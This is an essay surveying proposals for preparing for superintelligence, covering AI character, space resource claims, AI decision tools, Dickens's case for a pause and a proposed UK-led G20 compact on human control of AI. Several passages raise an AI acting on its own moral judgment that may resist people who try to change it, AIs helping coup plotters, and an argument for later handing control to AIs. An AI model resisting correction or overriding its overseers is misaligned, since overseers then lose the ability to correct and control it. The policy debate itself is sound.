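People may have to make some choices before they agree on what a viatopia is. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote in March 2026, lists projects roughly in order of how excited the two are about them, starting with work on AI character.

MacAskill describes a range of possible AI characters. At one end, the AI is like a hammer, which its owner can use to hit a nail or a person. At the other end, the AI has entirely its own goals and helps people if they pay it or if it feels like it. He wants something in between, with some concern for people other than the user. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* gives the example of a lorry driver who stops to help after a crash, even though this will delay the delivery.

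MacAskill would also like AIs to be uncertain about morality and to want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. He argues this is easier than giving them the right values, because an AI with a slightly faulty way of reasoning about ethics may notice and correct the fault, while one with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. But he doubts companies will build such AIs, because companies want predictable moral judgements and want to avoid controversy.

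The main practical proposal is an independent organisation that would test models under stress, for instance in very long conversations or alongside many other AIs, and compare their behaviour with what their developers promised. Researchers would also work on questions that the promises leave open, such as whether an AI should help with an apparent power grab that breaks no obvious law, or whether it should obey a law that nobody has enforced for a century.

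The case for starting now is that AIs already advise very many people, and MacAskill expects them to become most of the world's workforce. A few people at a handful of companies now decide what these AIs are like. Their choices may set precedents for superintelligence, and customers are still forming their expectations of AI. Early agreement between states could also matter. *AI character is a big deal* describes a scenario in which country B does not know whether country A's AI would obey an order to depose B's leaders, so B threatens to attack A's data centres. If both countries' AIs followed a constitution that the two had negotiated and could verify, B would have less to fear.

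Wiblin pointed out that many people find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against its plan to improve them as people, especially if its makers have values they dislike. MacAskill would allow only broad and uncontroversial aims, and nudges that users would welcome on reflection. The developer would still have to judge what users would welcome. MacAskill also concedes that there may be a major trade-off with correctability, since an AI that acts on its own idea of the good may resist people who want to change it.

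The training might also fail. A commenter on *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* suspected, from a few very small experiments, that ordinary training produces AIs that are nice to everyone but lack the judgement to recognise when niceness is a mistake. An AI that cooperated with people plotting against a parliament as readily as with the parliament itself would be a poor citizen. Independent testing could reveal this flaw, which would be useful even to people who want AI to be as obedient as possible.

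### Claims to resources in space

MacAskill expects that, unless somebody intervenes, the rule in space will be "seizers keepers": the first country or company to take a resource keeps it. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and whoever captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. If self-replicating machines doubled in number every month, for example, the leader would have 4,096 times as many as a rival that started with the same number a year later.

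MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a think tank on AI and space that is independent of the industry. The rules it might study include:

- export controls on the technology that self-replicating machines need
- inspection of every payload bound beyond Earth orbit
- equal shares of the solar system's resources for everyone alive, with some held back for future generations
- a ban on interstellar travel until 2100, or until people know how to govern across such distances.

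MacAskill also suggests rules that take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. People would have to define that trigger carefully, because ordinary satellite business could set it off long before anyone built a self-replicating factory. By one estimate that Forethought's researchers cite, the space industry is already about 0.6 per cent of the world economy, mostly from services such as communications and navigation.

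Early rules about mining the Moon could set precedents for the rest of space, and it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty. MacAskill expects governments to see the importance of space governance only a few years before large-scale settlement begins. Influencing policy is also cheap for now, because the whole space industry apparently spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying.

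Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less confident about this project than about the others, because space may not matter until late in an intelligence explosion. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that a leader could gain a decisive advantage without leaving it.

In Forethought's *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026), Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate how far a leader in space could exclude its rivals. Taking the best orbits and lunar sites would make a trillion-dollar presence in space only 5 to 7 per cent more expensive for a latecomer. Shooting down rivals' rockets during take-off would be far more effective, and the interceptors might cost $150 billion to $390 billion. They give a 5 per cent chance that an early lead in space becomes decisive, about 85 per cent that it is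 large but recoverable, and 10 per cent that space mostly reflects the balance of power on Earth.

A 5 per cent chance of one country or company dominating everyone else is serious, but the estimate suggests there may be more time than "seizers keepers" implies. The remedies also carry risks. A power that can enforce a ban on interstellar travel can also stop its rivals' permitted launches. Such a ban would be much safer if several countries shared the means of enforcing it.

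### AI tools for collective decisions

If many people share power, how they make decisions affects how good those decisions are. Suppose that 100 delegates vote on private claims in space. Forty want to allow the claims, 35 want one version of a ban, and 25 want another. If each delegate picks one option and the largest group wins, the claims are allowed, although 60 delegates oppose them. Under approval voting, delegates tick every option they can accept. If the opponents accept both versions of the ban, each version gets 60 votes, and the delegates only have to choose between the two.

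MacAskill hopes that AI could improve matters further by explaining issues to voters, letting them express their wishes in more detail, and simulating different procedures before a new institution adopts one. He and Moorhouse also want AI that finds compromises in complicated negotiations and AI that monitors agreements confidentially. Such a monitor could examine both sides' military secrets and report only whether each was keeping a treaty. Another tool would score public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of its benefit to come from deterring politicians and companies from misleading people.

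Decision procedures are hard to change because any change takes power from somebody, so the first procedures that new institutions adopt may last. Governments may also be slow to use AI advice because of privacy rules, slow procurement or leaders who never learn to trust it. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. He and Moorhouse think that getting AI that is good at philosophy and large-scale strategy even three to six months sooner could be a huge help. These skills are hard to train because developers have few answers they can check, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start collecting expert judgements of arguments now.

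The same abilities can do harm. AI could produce sophisticated arguments for false claims faster than people can check them, or give a great advantage to whoever first masters persuasion. Tools that publish intelligence from open sources could expose military weaknesses and make war more likely. A confidential monitor is only as trustworthy as the model inside it. Software that helps citizens cooperate can also help conspirators.

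Better tools may not remove the main obstacle, which is that those who won under the old rules have little reason to change them. Researchers have known of better voting methods for decades, yet MacAskill knows of no major institution that has made significant use of their findings. The best opportunities are probably in new institutions, before anybody knows who will benefit from their rules.

### Would research come too late?

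MacAskill often describes more research as the most important next step in this work. But in November 2025 the writer Michael Dickens argued that if transformative AI arrives within a decade, people will not solve post-alignment problems by researching them directly. He lists eight such problems, including misuse, AI welfare, gradual disempowerment and moral error, and compares them to philosophical problems on which people have made little progress in 300 years. Most researchers work on only one, although getting any of them wrong could be catastrophic.

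The table uses invented probabilities to show how strong this point is if all eight have to go right and each is independent of the others.

| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of solving all eight |
|---|---|
| 50% for each | 0.4% |
| 100% for one and 50% for the other seven | 0.8% |
| 60% for each | 1.7% |
| 90% for each | 43% |

Slightly improving the chances of solving every problem does more good here than completely solving one. The totals are too low if the problems are linked, for example because one wise government would handle most of them well. A failure could also do only limited damage. But the exact numbers do not affect Dickens's conclusion that people should look for measures that help with all the problems together. He considers four such measures.

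People could study which research would help most broadly. Dickens expects the returns from this to diminish quickly, because people have little time left and must settle on some plan.

People could pause frontier AI development until they know how to solve the problems that would remain after alignment. Dickens thinks these problems are in one way a stronger reason to pause than alignment is, because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment. They mostly ignore the other problems, apart from what he calls a weak effort by Anthropic on a few of them.

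People could stop at roughly human-level AI and use it as an assistant. This would still require a well-timed pause, because AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy. Dickens says the plan does not reduce the risk of misalignment. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people would have much better evidence that they could control human-level AI than that they could control a superintelligence.

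Finally, researchers could try to make a later, autonomous superintelligence more likely to solve the problems itself. Dickens knows of nobody working on this full-time. Training AI to do philosophy is hard because people cannot reliably judge its answers. AI companies would also have to adopt whatever methods researchers found, and the AI would have to act on its conclusions. He points out that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

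On balance, Dickens prefers a pause, though he doubts that people can achieve one or that it would be enough. Elsewhere he argues against building an aligned superintelligence first and reflecting afterwards. If its values are fixed, people must get moral philosophy right before they build it. If people can still correct it, the first person to control it could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access would not solve this, because some people will use it to do enormous harm. An AI that accepts correction only from accountable institutions, or that can improve its own moral reasoning, might avoid both dangers. Dickens accepts that a middle course may exist but thinks a workable version is very far off.

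### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

One reader replied to Dickens that a superintelligence with good enough values would probably solve the other problems, and that if its values were bad, nothing else would matter. On this view, alignment is still the most important problem.

The argument works for value alignment, but Dickens replied that almost nobody is working on that and that nearly all alignment research aims at intent alignment. An AI that merely obeyed could prove factory farming is wrong and still run the farms for an owner who didn't care. Another reader thought an aligned superintelligence would surely be better than humans at philosophy. Even if it were, its owners would still have to ask for its conclusions and accept them.

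*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses which problems people can leave to aligned superintelligence. Waiting seems sensible for deciding how best to use distant galaxies, as long as nobody claims them in the meantime. Waiting cannot work for choosing the superintelligence's own values, or for stopping a coup that uses earlier AI.

### Could a pause work?

Dickens himself raises the strongest objection to his proposal, which is that most people do not care much about the welfare of AIs or wild animals. They might use a pause for other things, and an aligned superintelligence might do more for those beings than people would. A pause looks more useful for dangers that people already fear, such as mass unemployment or dictatorship, because they have a reason to spend the extra time preventing them.

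A slowdown would also be hard to arrange. If either the United States or China slowed down, the other could race ahead. MacAskill sees some hope in the leaders' own interests. Both countries' leaders could lose power if the economy doubled every six months, so they might prefer a slower pace. Their spies would probably notice cheating, which would let each side respond in kind and make cooperation easier to sustain.

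A slowdown might need less trust than a full stop. In Forethought's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), Avi Parrack notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slower pace after several incidents with misaligned AI agents. Parrack argues that the United States can slow down and keep its lead because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If China had one unit of computing power and the United States had nine, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

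This supports running research below full speed for a while, which could give people time to test models and protect them from theft. It doesn't show that the United States could stop for the decades it might take to solve Dickens's problems, during which China could build more chips. A slowdown that relied on American dominance would also make it more important to know who controlled American AI.

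### What the British government is asking for

On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham had proposed a global agreement in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there.

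The Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. First, AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

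These measures are mainly about keeping control of AI, and there is good reason to want that. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The statement offers much less guidance on which humans should be in control. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which would exclude company boards and, taken literally, unelected rulers. But that condition is not one of the four guardrails, and it would be hard to add because the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia. The "we" in the first guardrail could be anyone. A president whose automated army obeyed every order, and who could correct it at any time,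 could abolish elections and still satisfy that guardrail. The disclosure and inspection rules apply to developers, so they would not restrain such a president. The signatories themselves would presumably decide who counts as a bad actor.

Burnham also leaves the process mostly open. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion, and the prime minister will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Neither step settles how states would resolve disagreements or how citizens would influence the result. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated law at home, so the British parliament may have to wait to set its own rules.

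A rule that humans must "always" keep control would also prevent a later handover to AIs that had proved wise and trustworthy, even if most people wanted one. MacAskill worries that people will give helpful and morally aligned AIs too little influence over the most important decisions. Requiring human control for now and reviewing the rule after a fixed period would respond to the Institute's warning without deciding for every later generation.

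Governments may find it easier to agree on a narrow safety rule than on who should hold power, which is a reason to keep the compact short. A short compact could still affect who holds power. It could let independent experts inspect governments' own military and police AI as well as companies' models, and it could commit every signatory to requiring its AIs to refuse to help with a coup.
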